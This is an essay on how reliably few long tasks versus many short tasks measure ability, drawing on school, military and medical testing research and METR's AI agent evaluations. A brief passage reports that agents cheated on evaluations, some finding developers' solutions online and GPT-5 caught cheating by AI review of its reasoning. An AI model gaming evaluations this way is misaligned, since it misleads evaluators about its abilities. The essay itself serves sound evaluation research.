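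Predictions must be checked against an outcome, which evaluators often lack. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but drops the test against an outside standard, because no accepted standard exists for the constructs it considers. Evaluators can instead infer a construct from the score and then an outcome from the construct, but the conclusion may be poorly supported even if both steps are well supported. The title of *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reflects this problem. Suppose a benchmark score correlates at 0.7 with research ability, and research ability correlates at 0.7 with usefulness in a laboratory. The correlation between the score and usefulness could be anything from about −0.02 to 1. Only a direct comparison, or a good theory of how the three are related,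 would narrow that range.

### Does the new description change anything?

Messick's description doesn't remove the trade-off. Two four-hour projects still have a reliability of 0.33 in the eight-hour example, and describing the problem differently doesn't help someone choose the better programmer. Some users do need the general claim. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company applying such a framework wants to know what a model could do across AI research, and it can't learn that from even an excellent description of 20 reproductions.

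In Messick's defence, his description makes clear which claim the company has to give up. On his account, the company has support for a claim about particular tasks, but it must test more widely or find other evidence before making the general claim. "Valid but unreliable" makes it sound as though the general claim stands with a wide margin of error.

How much this matters depends on how the evaluator chose the tasks. If the tasks are a random draw from a defined domain, the evaluator can calculate a margin of error, so the language of reliability works well and is more informative than Messick's. Even three passes out of three then give some evidence about the domain, though it is weak. The evaluator can't calculate a margin of error after picking the tasks by hand, or when the claim concerns a construct that the tasks only partly cover. Messick's wording is more accurate in these cases,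 which are usual with a few long tasks.

A user may also be able to act without establishing the general claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that when evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, assessors ask whether the same action would be justified under all of them. If a company would add the same safeguards whether its agent reproduces 40% or 90% of papers, it doesn't need to find out which is true before adding them.

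Messick's contrast is least convincing where he treats description and interpretation as competitors. A detailed record of how an agent traced a failed experiment to a faulty data file describes a single task, but it is also evidence of the agent's process, which belongs to the substantive aspect of validity. If the agent works the same way on other tasks, studying one task closely could support a general claim without a large sample of tasks.

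## The case for a few long tasks examined closely

The most direct argument for depth is that some abilities appear only in extended work. Someone answering a short question rarely has to make a plan, notice that it is failing and decide what to do next, so adding more short questions would do little to test these abilities.

### Abilities that need time to appear

Grant Wiggins, an American educator who campaigned for "authentic" assessment, argued in 1993 that good performance is more than the sum of separately practised skills, so testing the skills one at a time misses the judgement needed to combine them. The testing specialist E. F. Lindquist had similarly written in 1951 that test questions should make examinees do the same things, however complex, that the real situation requires. Linn, Baker and Dunbar quote him in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment* (1991) and add that multiple-choice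 scores matter mainly as indicators of some other performance. The further the indicator is from the goal, the more likely schools are to distort their teaching to raise scores.

A long task is more than a series of short ones because its parts depend on each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

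A made-up example shows how short tasks could miss this. A project has 20 steps, all of which must be right in the end, and two agents each get a step right 95% of the time on the first try. The first agent later repairs four out of five of its mistakes, so each step ends up right 99% of the time, while the second repairs none. On short tasks of one step each, with no chance to fix mistakes, both agents would average 95%, however many tasks were used. On the whole project, the first succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20) and the second 36% (0.95^20).

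A single project would not reliably reveal it either. If each agent tries the project once and the evaluator records only pass or fail, the better agent scores higher 52% of the time, the two tie 41%, and the worse agent scores higher 7%. Reading the logs helps because the evaluator can see whether an agent repaired a mistake. But each agent makes only one initial mistake per project on average, and in 36% of attempts it makes none. A long log may therefore contain very little evidence about the ability the long task was set to measure.

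An evaluator could also give the examinee a half-finished project containing a mistake and ask what to do next. Each task might take ten minutes, leaving time to test many different mistakes. Short tasks can therefore sample these abilities to some extent, but they can't easily reproduce a mistake the examinee made an hour earlier as part of a plan that still seems sensible. An evaluator would need results from both kinds of task to find out whether skill at finding planted mistakes predicts recovery from the examinee's own mistakes.

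### Why realism is not enough

Linn and colleagues were sympathetic to performance assessment but warned that the appearance of validity "is not enough". They proposed eight criteria for judging any assessment: its consequences, its fairness, how far results transfer to other tasks, the complexity of the thinking it requires, the quality of its content, how much of the subject it covers, whether students find it meaningful, and its cost.

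Long tasks can fail several of these criteria. Writing a geometry proof may involve complex reasoning, or the student may have memorised the proof. Linn and colleagues describe a New York teacher who won recognition for students' results on a state geometry exam, when the students had memorised the twelve proofs that might appear on it. Long tasks can also make a test less fair. Longer reading passages are more like the stories and textbooks that children read, but a test has room for fewer of them, which makes it harder to balance topics familiar to different groups of children.

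AI evaluators have had similar trouble with real programming work. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from open-source software projects. An AI system writes code to resolve each issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on that code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers wrote this material for each other, often during long exchanges. As a result, the problem description, the accepted solution and the tests do not always match. Some tests check for one particular change and may reject a different solution that works. In such cases, taking the task from real life makes the score less accurate.

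### Judging a whole body of work

Pamela Moss defended a different way of using long performances in a 1994 article, "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" In a conventional assessment, raters score each piece of work independently and the evaluator combines the marks. Moss contrasted this with how a university hires a lecturer. Committee members read each candidate's publications, teaching materials and references, interpret each part in light of the others, and argue about what the evidence shows. Candidates submit different work, so the committee has no standard set of scores for calculating a reliability coefficient. When members disagree, they go back to the evidence instead of averaging their opinions. Moss argued that informed readers could reach a sound judgement this way, and that knowing the candidate's circumstances could help.

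Some evidence supports relying on informed readers. *Coming to Terms*, a book on writing assessment, reports that at the University of Pittsburgh, teachers with recent experience of a writing course agreed more about which students belonged in it than readers without that experience did. The university then restricted placement decisions to teachers who had just taught the course. In *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) drew on Moss to argue that judgement in context should play a greater part in assessment, alongside standardised methods. All three worked for the Queensland board responsible for senior secondary studies.

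The hiring comparison is a better argument for judging a body of work than for judging one long task. A candidate's file might contain ten papers and materials from several courses, so the committee has breadth as well as depth. A committee that had read only one paper, however carefully, would have much weaker evidence about the candidate.

Mislevy (1994) replied in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that the answer to Moss's question depends on what "reliability" means. There can be validity without particular statistics, such as correlations between raters, but not without evidence that is credible enough for the intended conclusion. Readers who uncritically accept evidence that may be misleading, unrepresentative or fraudulent would reach the correct conclusion only by coincidence. On this view, a hiring committee can do without a reliability coefficient, but it needs some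 reason to think that another competent committee, or a different selection of the candidate's work, would have led to the same decision.

Moss's later work provides evidence on both possibilities. In *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, Schutz and Moss (2004) had three pairs of experienced teachers read the same portfolio by a new English teacher, which included videos of lessons, students' work and the teacher's commentary. On a four-point scale with a pass mark of 2, the pairs gave it 1, 3 and 4. They noticed much the same things and broadly agreed about what good teaching is. But one pair took the teacher's frequent remarks about weaker students as a sign of low expectations, while the others took many of the same remarks as concern. In interviews, four of the six readers accepted that a different score might be right.

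All three pairs gave a second portfolio a 1. The trainers had chosen it as a clear example of its level and had identified the first as difficult to score, so experienced readers may be able to recognise ambiguous cases in advance. The first portfolio shows that careful readers with a great deal of evidence can reach opposite conclusions, although two portfolios are too few to show how common such cases are. Schutz and Moss think richer evidence makes agreement harder, and they warn that a common remedy, having different people score separate parts of a portfolio, tends to hide the ambiguity.

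A companion study varied the work instead of the readers. Moss, Sutherland and colleagues (2004), in *Interrogating the Generalizability of Portfolio Assessments of Beginning Teachers*, made 29 comparisons between a teacher's portfolio and further evidence of the same teacher's work. In 13 of them the teacher completed a second portfolio in the same year, and in the other 16 a researcher observed the teacher's classes for three to five days. The researchers asked for a second class that was as different as possible from the one in the first portfolio. The new evidence changed their overall judgement in some cases, but not in most. One teacher taught the same novel to two classes. The first, whose students the teacher called "bright and fun", had group work and open-ended questions. The second spent much more time on recitation, and the teacher blamed the students' behaviour and the choice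 of book when lessons went badly. Someone who read only the first portfolio could not have known that the teaching differed between the two classes.

Because the teachers were volunteers and the researchers were looking for discrepancies, Moss and colleagues do not estimate how often discrepancies occur. They conclude that a passing portfolio shows that a teacher and a group of students can work in the required way "in at least one instance". They also cite a more favourable result for a broader assessment, the American certificate for experienced teachers. In a study of 65 teachers, researchers used ratings based on classroom visits and interviews to identify who held the certificate, and were right for 84%. This is encouraging for realistic tasks, but the certificate combined ten of them at the time, rather than one or two.

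### Automatic scoring against human review

A four-hour project usually differs from a six-minute task in at least three ways. It takes longer, it is more realistic, and someone is more likely to read the work closely instead of marking it automatically. An evaluator can vary these separately, for instance by reading short answers closely or marking a week's work with an automatic test. If long projects reveal something that short tasks don't, any of the three differences could be the reason.

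The AI evidence is clearest about how to score tasks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. Evaluators scored the agent's code automatically, using hidden tests from the developers' solutions. They also read 15 of its submissions to judge whether a project could accept them without substantial further work.

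The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions was acceptable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the average time to do an issue from scratch. The success rate of zero therefore understates the agent's work, which was often mostly complete.

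The samples are also small. Even if reviewers would accept half of all submissions that pass the tests, they would reject all four in a sample of four about one time in sixteen. The reviewers were METR staff, not the projects' own maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. Both projects had unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and the agent used only basic tools.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The code came from five models, the most recent being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 265 pieces had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written the code.

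That figure is the kind of evidence about error that Mislevy asked for. Before adjustment, the models' average success rate was 35 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic grader. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% would become 50%, and the gap shrank to 24 points. Inconsistent or changing human standards may therefore account for nearly a third of the original gap. The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code, which may not be true. Even with the adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code that passes the tests.

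Automatic scoring missed a great deal even on small tasks. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, so length does not explain this result. The result also does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

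### Realistic and messy tasks

The 2025 study also gives a rough indication of how much realism matters when the scoring method stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% success rate on METR's purpose-built tasks of about an hour. On the real issues, which were slightly longer, it passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR takes this as substantial evidence that working code was no harder to write for the real issues. That seems too confident, since the 95% interval for the 38% runs from 19% to 57%. But the drop from 38% to zero when people read the submissions is much larger than any difference between the two kinds of task.

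Other features of real work may matter more. The writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's purpose-built tasks are too artificial to support broad conclusions about AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes five differences from real work that METR itself had listed:

- Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be.
- The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with others.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
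- Single mistakes seldom have serious consequences.
- The environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

METR had also rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors intended to capture such differences, and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Witkin points out that no model in the original research, published in March 2025, succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. He argues that this should have been the main result because these tasks are the most realistic.

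The finding supports part of the case for depth, because a test made up entirely of clean tasks would have made these models look more capable than they are. It is weaker evidence that messiness itself lowered the success rate. The messier tasks might also be longer or need more specialised knowledge, and a raw success rate does not separate these explanations. Even the results on these tasks may be too favourable, because they are only the messier half of a set that METR describes as cleaner than most paid work. The 30% figure covers only models available by March 2025, so it does not describe current systems.

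In 2026, an analyst tried, with little success, to identify which features make tasks hard for AI. The analyst had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rate METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could check its own score with little effort and whether an expert could easily hand over the work partway through. The analyst then tested whether the ratings explained why four recent models did better or worse on a task than its length would predict. Models did slightly better when they could solve a task by combining approaches they already knew. Of the features tested, this was the only one with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

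The other features may still matter. Nearly all the tasks were software work with automatic scoring, so they varied little in some of the ways Witkin considers important, and the model's ratings may have been poor. But evaluators cannot yet rely on a short checklist of features to choose a few long tasks that will expose an agent's weaknesses.

There is even less evidence that length itself tests a separate ability. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but this may be because longer tasks have more steps where they can go wrong. To show that a separate ability is involved, an evaluator would have to find agents that do equally well on the individual steps but differ on the whole task, as in the 20-step example. Neither the comparison of scoring methods nor the messiness ratings tested this.

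### What one case can establish

One closely examined success can prove that something is possible. If an agent completes a project that experts thought no AI system could do, that single attempt refutes them, provided that the agent did the work itself. Checking whether it did requires reading the run closely. In the 2025 study, some agents found the original developers' solution online, and METR excluded those runs. A company that wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all may need only one such success to act.

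A single failure proves less, because the agent might have succeeded with better tools, clearer instructions or another attempt. Neither result is much evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Even if the task was drawn at random from the domain, an agent with a 5% success rate would have a one in twenty chance of passing, and an agent with a 95% success rate would have the same chance of failing. A detailed record of the attempt narrows the range of plausible success rates only if there is reason to think the same thing would happen on other tasks.

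Reading an agent's work can also show how it produced a result. METR published the code from one of its 18 tasks, which was to write a function that extracts part of a text while treating each emoji as a single character. The agent's function counts characters by adding one to the number of boundaries between them, so it counts an empty text as having one character. It then checks whether the count is zero, which it never can be. The function still gives the right answer for an empty text, because any part of an empty text is also empty. It would therefore pass a test that checked only the output for this case, but a reader can see that the agent's reasoning was mistaken. Other tasks would be needed to find out whether the agent often makes this kind of mistake.

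Close reading used to be a reason for setting few tasks, since people can read only so much. That limit is weaker for AI evaluations. METR makes six attempts at each task in its main set, about a thousand in all. It uses language models and keyword searches as well as people to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged attempts. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, another OpenAI model, detected many cases of cheating. Evaluators can therefore combine close reading with many tasks, but they need to check the AI readers too. Several copies of the same model may agree about a record because they have all made the same mistake.

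## The case for many tasks: how poorly one performance predicts another

Advocates of breadth reply that however closely the evaluator reads the result, a realistic task is only one sample from a large domain, so a score on it is useful only to the extent that scores on other tasks from that domain would agree with it. If the same people did best on every task, one long task would be enough to rank them. Around 1990, researchers had good opportunities to check whether this was true, because several American states were experimenting with practical tasks in their tests.

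### How much results change from task to task

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed five data sets in the same way. For one of them, 186 American fifth and sixth graders each did the three science investigations that Crooks and colleagues discuss. The pupils found out which of three paper towels held the most water, used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six closed boxes, and tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry and light or dark surroundings. Two raters marked the work of a smaller group, so the analysis could separate disagreement between raters from differences between tasks.

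The mathematics data came from three written tasks. In one, pupils described a green rectangle as if over the telephone, so that a friend could draw it. California's statewide science assessment sent pupils round five stations of about 15 minutes each, including one where they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. In the two military data sets, marine riflemen did 35 tasks, such as giving first aid and preparing a helicopter landing zone, and navy machinist's mates did 11 in a ship's engine room.

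| Examinees | Task-specific share of variation | Coefficient for one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pupils, science investigations | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| 105 pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| 120 pupils, California science | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| 26 navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, even the highest coefficient, 0.32, means that two randomly chosen pupils would keep the same order on a second task only about 60% of the time. For the riflemen the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. By contrast, the five soldiers Shavelson invented to explain the theory kept the same order on every task.

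Disagreement between raters hardly mattered in any of the five. In the California results, which Brennan reproduces in full, the variance was 0.298 for lasting differences between pupils, 0.493 for combinations of pupil and task, 0.092 for the difficulty of tasks and 0.148 for the unexplained remainder. The other components, all of which involve raters, were each 0.003 or less. With three raters marking all five tasks, the coefficient was 0.73. One rater marking ten tasks would give 0.82, even though each pupil would receive ten marks instead of fifteen. An unlimited number of raters would raise the five-task figure only to 0.75.

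Shavelson and colleagues estimate that a dependable science score takes two and a half hours of testing per pupil, at 15 minutes a station. That is enough time for ten tasks, which Brennan calculates are needed to judge a pupil's absolute level. Ranking pupils needs only eight or nine. Brennan also applies the measurement error to a pass mark of 2 on the California scale, which runs from 0 to 4. After eight tasks, a school could be 95% confident of a correct decision only for pupils who averaged at least 2.6 or at most 1.4. The same calculation for a single task gives limits of about 3.7 and 0.3, so only a mark of 4 or 0 would give that confidence.

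The figure of 35 tasks for the riflemen looks too high, since a coefficient of 0.12 implies only about 29. A small rater effect could explain the difference. If one examiner marks all the tasks and is consistently generous to particular marines, adding tasks does not reduce that error. The error would raise the number from 29 to 35 if it accounted for just half a percent of the variation.

Results like these also appeared when the domain was narrower than "science" and when the tasks were more alike, although supporters of the new tests had blamed the breadth of the domain and the differences between tasks. California designed its assessment to fit the state's own science curriculum, and pupils' results still varied greatly between stations. Shavelson and colleagues found that the pupils who did well also changed from one mystery box to the next, although all six boxes were the same kind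 of electrical puzzle.

Task-specific variation was much larger in the three science investigations, where pupils chose their own method, than at California's science stations, where they were told which steps to follow. The researchers suggest that this freedom partly explains the larger variation, though the two groups of pupils may also have differed. If they are right, some of the freedom that makes a task realistic also makes its result less general.

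### Drawing tasks from a whole job

The military figures matter because a job contains far more tasks than a test can cover. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) says that military jobs contain up to 800 tasks, but only 15 to 30 would fit into the six to eight hours available for testing. With one rater, the navy's 11 engine-room tasks would have a coefficient of about 0.72, so even a fairly long practical test would fall short of 0.80.

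These calculations assume that the tasks are drawn at random, but most of the armed services had experts choose them. This was because a random draw might miss an essential part of the job or produce a test that Congress would not accept as resembling it. The National Research Council still preferred random sampling within each main area of the job, because it lets an evaluator calculate a margin of error for the whole domain.

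The navy's test for radio operators shows the risk of leaving the choice of tasks to experts. On average, 36% of operators had performed each of the job's 124 tasks. For the 22 tasks the experts chose, the average was 60%. The Council suggests treating a sample as unrepresentative on some feature if its average is more than two standard errors from the domain's average, and here the difference is about five. A coefficient calculated from those 22 tasks would describe the common parts of the job much better than the rare ones.

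### Trying the same task twice

Most of these examinees did each task only once, so the differences in their scores from task to task are partly luck. Lee Cronbach, Robert Linn, Robert Brennan and Edward Haertel made this criticism in 1997. A pupil who does well with the towels and badly with the bugs might get the opposite results next time.

In the 1993 article, two raters marked the notebooks of 26 pupils who did the towel and bug investigations in May and again in October. Lasting differences between pupils accounted for only 4% of the variation in scores. Lasting differences in how pupils did on particular tasks accounted for 32%, and changes in those differences from May to October accounted for 59%. So almost two-thirds of what would have looked like task-specific variation in a single session was inconsistency on the same task. The estimated variance for combinations of pupil and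 occasion was zero, so pupils did not have generally good or bad days.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 26 pupils and two tasks. Nearly everyone also did well, with average marks of about 4.5 out of 6, which left little room for lasting differences to appear. The repeat data come from *On the Stability of Performance Assessments* (Ruiz-Primo, Baxter and Shavelson, 1993), a study of 29 pupils. The two attempts were five months apart, so some of the inconsistency may reflect learning or forgetting. Brennan reports that the other studies with two occasions also usually found that inconsistency on a task was the larger component, but he warns against drawing general conclusions from so few studies.

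The original team accepted the criticism in 1999 and reanalysed the data in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*. They concluded that lasting task-specific strengths and inconsistency on the same task both played a large part. This did not change how many tasks an evaluator needs. An examinee's aptitude and luck both vary from task to task, so averaging over more tasks reduces the error from both.

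Whether results vary because of pupils' steady strengths or their inconsistency affects which remedies are likely to work. If pupils had steady strengths, an evaluator could sort tasks into similar groups and take a few from each instead of setting a large number. Sorting doesn't reduce the error from inconsistency. Repeating a task does, but it doesn't reduce the error from lasting differences in how well each pupil does on particular tasks. With the variances from the 26 pupils, ten tasks done once each give an error of 0.18 in the average score, five tasks done twice give 0.24, and one task done ten times gives 0.75. Repeats help to show why results differ, but for the same number of attempts, new tasks reduce the error more.

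### Do other methods give the same answer?

A cheaper method of testing might make it practical to set more tasks. Shavelson and colleagues therefore tested all 186 pupils on the box and bug investigations in four ways: expert observation, the pupils' own notebooks, a computer simulation and short written questions. Average marks ranged from 3.90 on the computer simulation to 1.85 on the short questions. Notebook scores correlated well with the observers' scores, at 0.84 for the boxes and 0.71 for the bugs. But the average correlation between any two methods was only 0.42, and the researchers concluded that "methods do not converge".

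Their own variances suggest a different explanation, that the low agreement between methods is largely another result of having few tasks. A large variance for combinations of pupil and method would show that some pupils are consistently better suited to one method, but it was just 0.14. The variance for combinations of pupil and task was 0.70, and the remainder, which includes luck, was 1.30. The 0.42 comes from averaging over only two tasks. With the same variances and unlimited tasks, it would be 0.86.

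The 1999 reanalysis similarly found that observation, notebooks and computer simulation were equally exchangeable, within limits set by how much pupils' performance varied across tasks and occasions. It did not extend this finding to short written questions, so it does not justify replacing every practical task with a written one.

### Three-hour tasks in mathematics

The New Standards Project, a partnership of American states and school districts, tried mathematics tasks that were much longer than California's 15-minute stations. They took between one and three hours, including some preparation that did not count towards the mark. The project also tried one-hour "short forms", each typically with four short questions marked right or wrong. *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (Linn, Burton and colleagues, 1995) compared how well the two formats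 judged a pupil's absolute level.

With two raters, the best of six sets of long tasks would need about eight tasks to reach 0.80, or at least eight hours and possibly many more. Some of the other sets would not reach 0.80 with fifteen tasks. Both pairs of short forms would reach it with about four forms, or four hours.

The reason is that the long tasks spread pupils less far apart, whereas the budget formula assumes that lasting differences between pupils stay the same. The variance between pupils was between 0.11 and 0.34 on the long tasks, but 0.64 and 0.84 on the short forms. The variance for combinations of pupil and task was similar for both, at roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

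Part of this gap may come from the marking, because raters gave each long task a single mark on a four-point scale, while a short form's mark was the sum of four separate answers. The advantage of short forms is also smaller if the aim is to estimate a pupil's mark to within a fixed number of points. The researchers estimate that a standard error of a quarter of a point would require 11 to 16 long tasks or 9 to 12 short forms. The short forms would still take less time in total unless every long task lasted only an hour.

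The project also provides a small test of the claim that long tasks draw on separate abilities. In one set, 54 pupils did two long tasks and two short forms. Averaged over pairs of raters, the correlation was about 0.12 between the long tasks, 0.56 between the short forms, and 0.36 between a long task and a short form. For these pupils, a short form predicted performance on a long task better than the other long task did. Correcting the 0.36 for unreliability gives a value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation and shows how imprecise the data are. Linn and colleagues saw no sign in the data that the two formats measured distinctly different things. This result comes from school mathematics in sessions of a few hours and may not hold for projects that last days.

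### From one patient to a circuit of stations

Medical researchers met the same problem while studying how doctors think. In 1978 Arthur Elstein and colleagues reported that a person's success at solving clinical problems varied considerably from case to case. They concluded that success depended more on knowledge of the particular problem than on general problem-solving skill. The finding became known as case specificity, which *Assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation in modern test theory* describes as unstable performance across clinical cases.

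The explanation for this finding is less certain. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether case specificity is a real phenomenon or a product of measurement error. They observe that clinical skill is far harder to define and measure precisely than thumb length, and that psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning on the error in measuring it. Cronbach and his co-authors raised a similar doubt about pupils. A student who diagnoses one patient correctly and misses the next may lack knowledge of the second disease, or may be inconsistent on both. Either way, an examiner who wants to rank students needs more cases.

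The traditional long case was especially vulnerable to this problem because a candidate's result could depend on one or two patients. *The reliability of long and short cases undertaken as practice* estimates the reliability of a single long case at 0.36 in the Royal Australasian College of Physicians examination and 0.22 when candidates did one at work as practice. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would therefore take about seven examination cases or fourteen practice cases. Scores on two practice cases correlated at 0.46 with scores on two examination cases. This is about as high as their reliabilities allow, so the two kinds of case seem to measure much the same ability.

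Many medical schools replaced the long case with objective structured clinical examinations, the circuits of short stations. Their designers hoped that standard patients and marking schemes would make scores more reliable. According to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, the improvement came mainly from something else, since each candidate now saw more cases and more examiners. They compare reliability across methods for equal amounts of testing time:

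| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long case with a real patient | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circuit of stations | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Full written simulation of a patient | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Short written case with key questions | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The four-hour figure for the long case refers to testing time spread across several patients. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading the table too strictly, because each row comes from a single study and the designs differed. The table cannot show that long cases are better than stations, or that full simulations are better than short written cases. But it also doesn't support the idea that a shorter or more standardised format is always more reliable per hour.

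Wass and colleagues (2001), in *Standardized or real patients to test clinical competence?*, gave final-year students two history-taking long cases and estimated how many a reliable examination would need. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reports that, with three and a half hours for history-taking, the long cases were as reliable as OSCE stations. The old long-case examination was therefore unreliable mainly because candidates did so few cases.

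The two surgical examinations compared earlier are also closer in reliability, for the same testing time, than they seem. If both had a reliability of 0.8, cutting the one with eight half-hour stations from four hours to three would leave six stations and lower its reliability to 0.75. The other, with 38 short stations, would have a reliability of 0.8 in the same three hours. An examiner who thinks four and a half minutes is too short to see how a candidate reasons might accept the lower reliability.

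The testing time needed also depends on the skill. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* cites a finding that two hours of stations gave a coefficient of 0.7 for communication, while history-taking needed six hours. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* (Espada-Salgado, Ramirez-Mora and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 63 dentistry studies and gives examples of reliabilities from about 0.61 to 0.86. One of those studies estimated that an examination needed about 12 stations to rank students but 17 to decide who should pass, because differences in station difficulty matter for a pass mark.

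### Is the variation between cases or within them?

Some research seems to show that cases matter much less than this. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006), in *How specific is case specificity?*, analysed three written examinations that 6,342 graduating medical students took in Canada. Each examination had about 35 cases, with one or more questions per case. The variance for combinations of student and case was 0.0195, compared with 0.1106 for combinations of student and question. About 80% of the error came from questions within cases.

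This finding challenges the usual account of case specificity. If students' performance on a case depended on whether they knew the disease, their answers to questions about the same patient should have been more consistent than they were. But the finding does not support using a few long cases. Students often answer one question well and another badly even when both are about the same patient, so one answer is poor evidence about the next, and the examiner needs a large sample of answers.

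Whether those answers should come from many cases or few depends on the time it takes to read a case. Error from combinations of student and case shrinks only as cases are added, while error from questions shrinks with the total number of questions. Let a be the time to read a case and b the time to answer one question. For a fixed total time, the number of questions per case that gives the smallest error is

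√(a/b × question variance/case variance)

where both variances are for combinations with the student. With the Canadian figures, the answer is 2.4 if reading a case takes as long as answering a question. It rises to 4.8 if reading takes four times as long. Norman and colleagues likewise found that two or three questions per case worked best, although the gain was modest. Reliability was 0.541 with one question per case and never higher than 0.579. Their result supports asking a few more questions once a student has read a case, in an examination that still has dozens of cases.

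The Korean study mentioned earlier, *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, reports a figure of about 2% or less for cases. Unlike the Canadian figure of 0.0195, this percentage measures how much the cases differed in difficulty. It does not show whether different students did well on different cases, so it is not stronger evidence for the same point, although it may seem to be. Similarly, the 51% to 58% that the study attributes to items within cases reflects the difficulty of those items, which does not affect the ranking of students who face the same ones.

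Variance for combinations of student and case does affect ranking. It made up only 1.7% to 2.6% of the total, but lasting differences between students accounted for even less, at 1.1% to 1.5%. On every day of the examination, students differed more in which cases suited them than in their general level.

Each student's score was averaged over about 160 checklist items but only eight cases, so averaging reduced the large item-level variance far more than the small case-level variance. On the first day, combinations of student and case accounted for 2.6% of the total variation but about 55% of the error in the final score. Based on the study's variances, doubling the number of items in the same eight cases would have raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.76, while doubling the number of cases would have raised it to 0.83. Even with unlimited items in the eight cases, the coefficient would not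 have exceeded 0.82.

Extra items may still be the practical choice, because they can need almost no extra resources. The schools calculated that two more cases would require 32 more physician examiners and eight more people trained to play patients. But the researchers acknowledge that some cases have a limited number of useful questions, and that padding a checklist with trivial items would make the test less valid.

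### Averages for schools

A score that describes a group also requires fewer tasks per person than one that describes an individual. Shavelson and colleagues analysed the California results for eight pupils in each of 15 schools. They estimated that ranking the schools with a coefficient of about 0.80 would take 25 pupils doing ten tasks each, or 100 pupils doing five. Judging each school's absolute level would take more, such as 100 pupils doing 12 tasks.

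Testing more pupils cannot fully replace setting more tasks, because schools, like pupils, do better on some tasks than on others. One school may have taught a unit on water quality, and another may have spent more time on rocks. These task-specific differences between schools accounted for 7% of the variation, as much as lasting differences between schools. If every pupil did the same single task, the coefficient for ranking schools would stay below 0.5 however many pupils took part.

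A school can be tested on many tasks even if each pupil does only a few, as in the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Suppose 100 pupils in each school do one California task each, with ten pupils on each of ten tasks. The same variances would give a coefficient of about 0.81 for ranking schools. This is slightly higher than if all 100 pupils did the same five tasks, and the testing would take a fifth of the time. Each pupil's own score would still depend on 15 minutes' work at a single station.

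## Whether AI agents vary from task to task as people do

The four views disagree about how far performance depends on the particular task, whether long tasks measure something that short ones do not, and which claim the score has to support. On the first question, the evidence for people is fairly consistent. Pupils, marines and medical students who did well on one task often did poorly on the next. AI agents could vary less than people do, since the same model does all the writing, programming and searching, or they could vary more, since developers train models heavily on some kinds of work and hardly at all on others.

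### How testing an agent differs from testing a person

An evaluator can delete everything an agent has done and set the same task again a minute later, and the agent will not remember the first attempt. Reruns therefore give a much cleaner measure of luck than retesting the pupils who repeated their science investigations after five months, whose memories could not be erased. This holds only for a fixed version of the model, because a published task may end up in the next version's training data.

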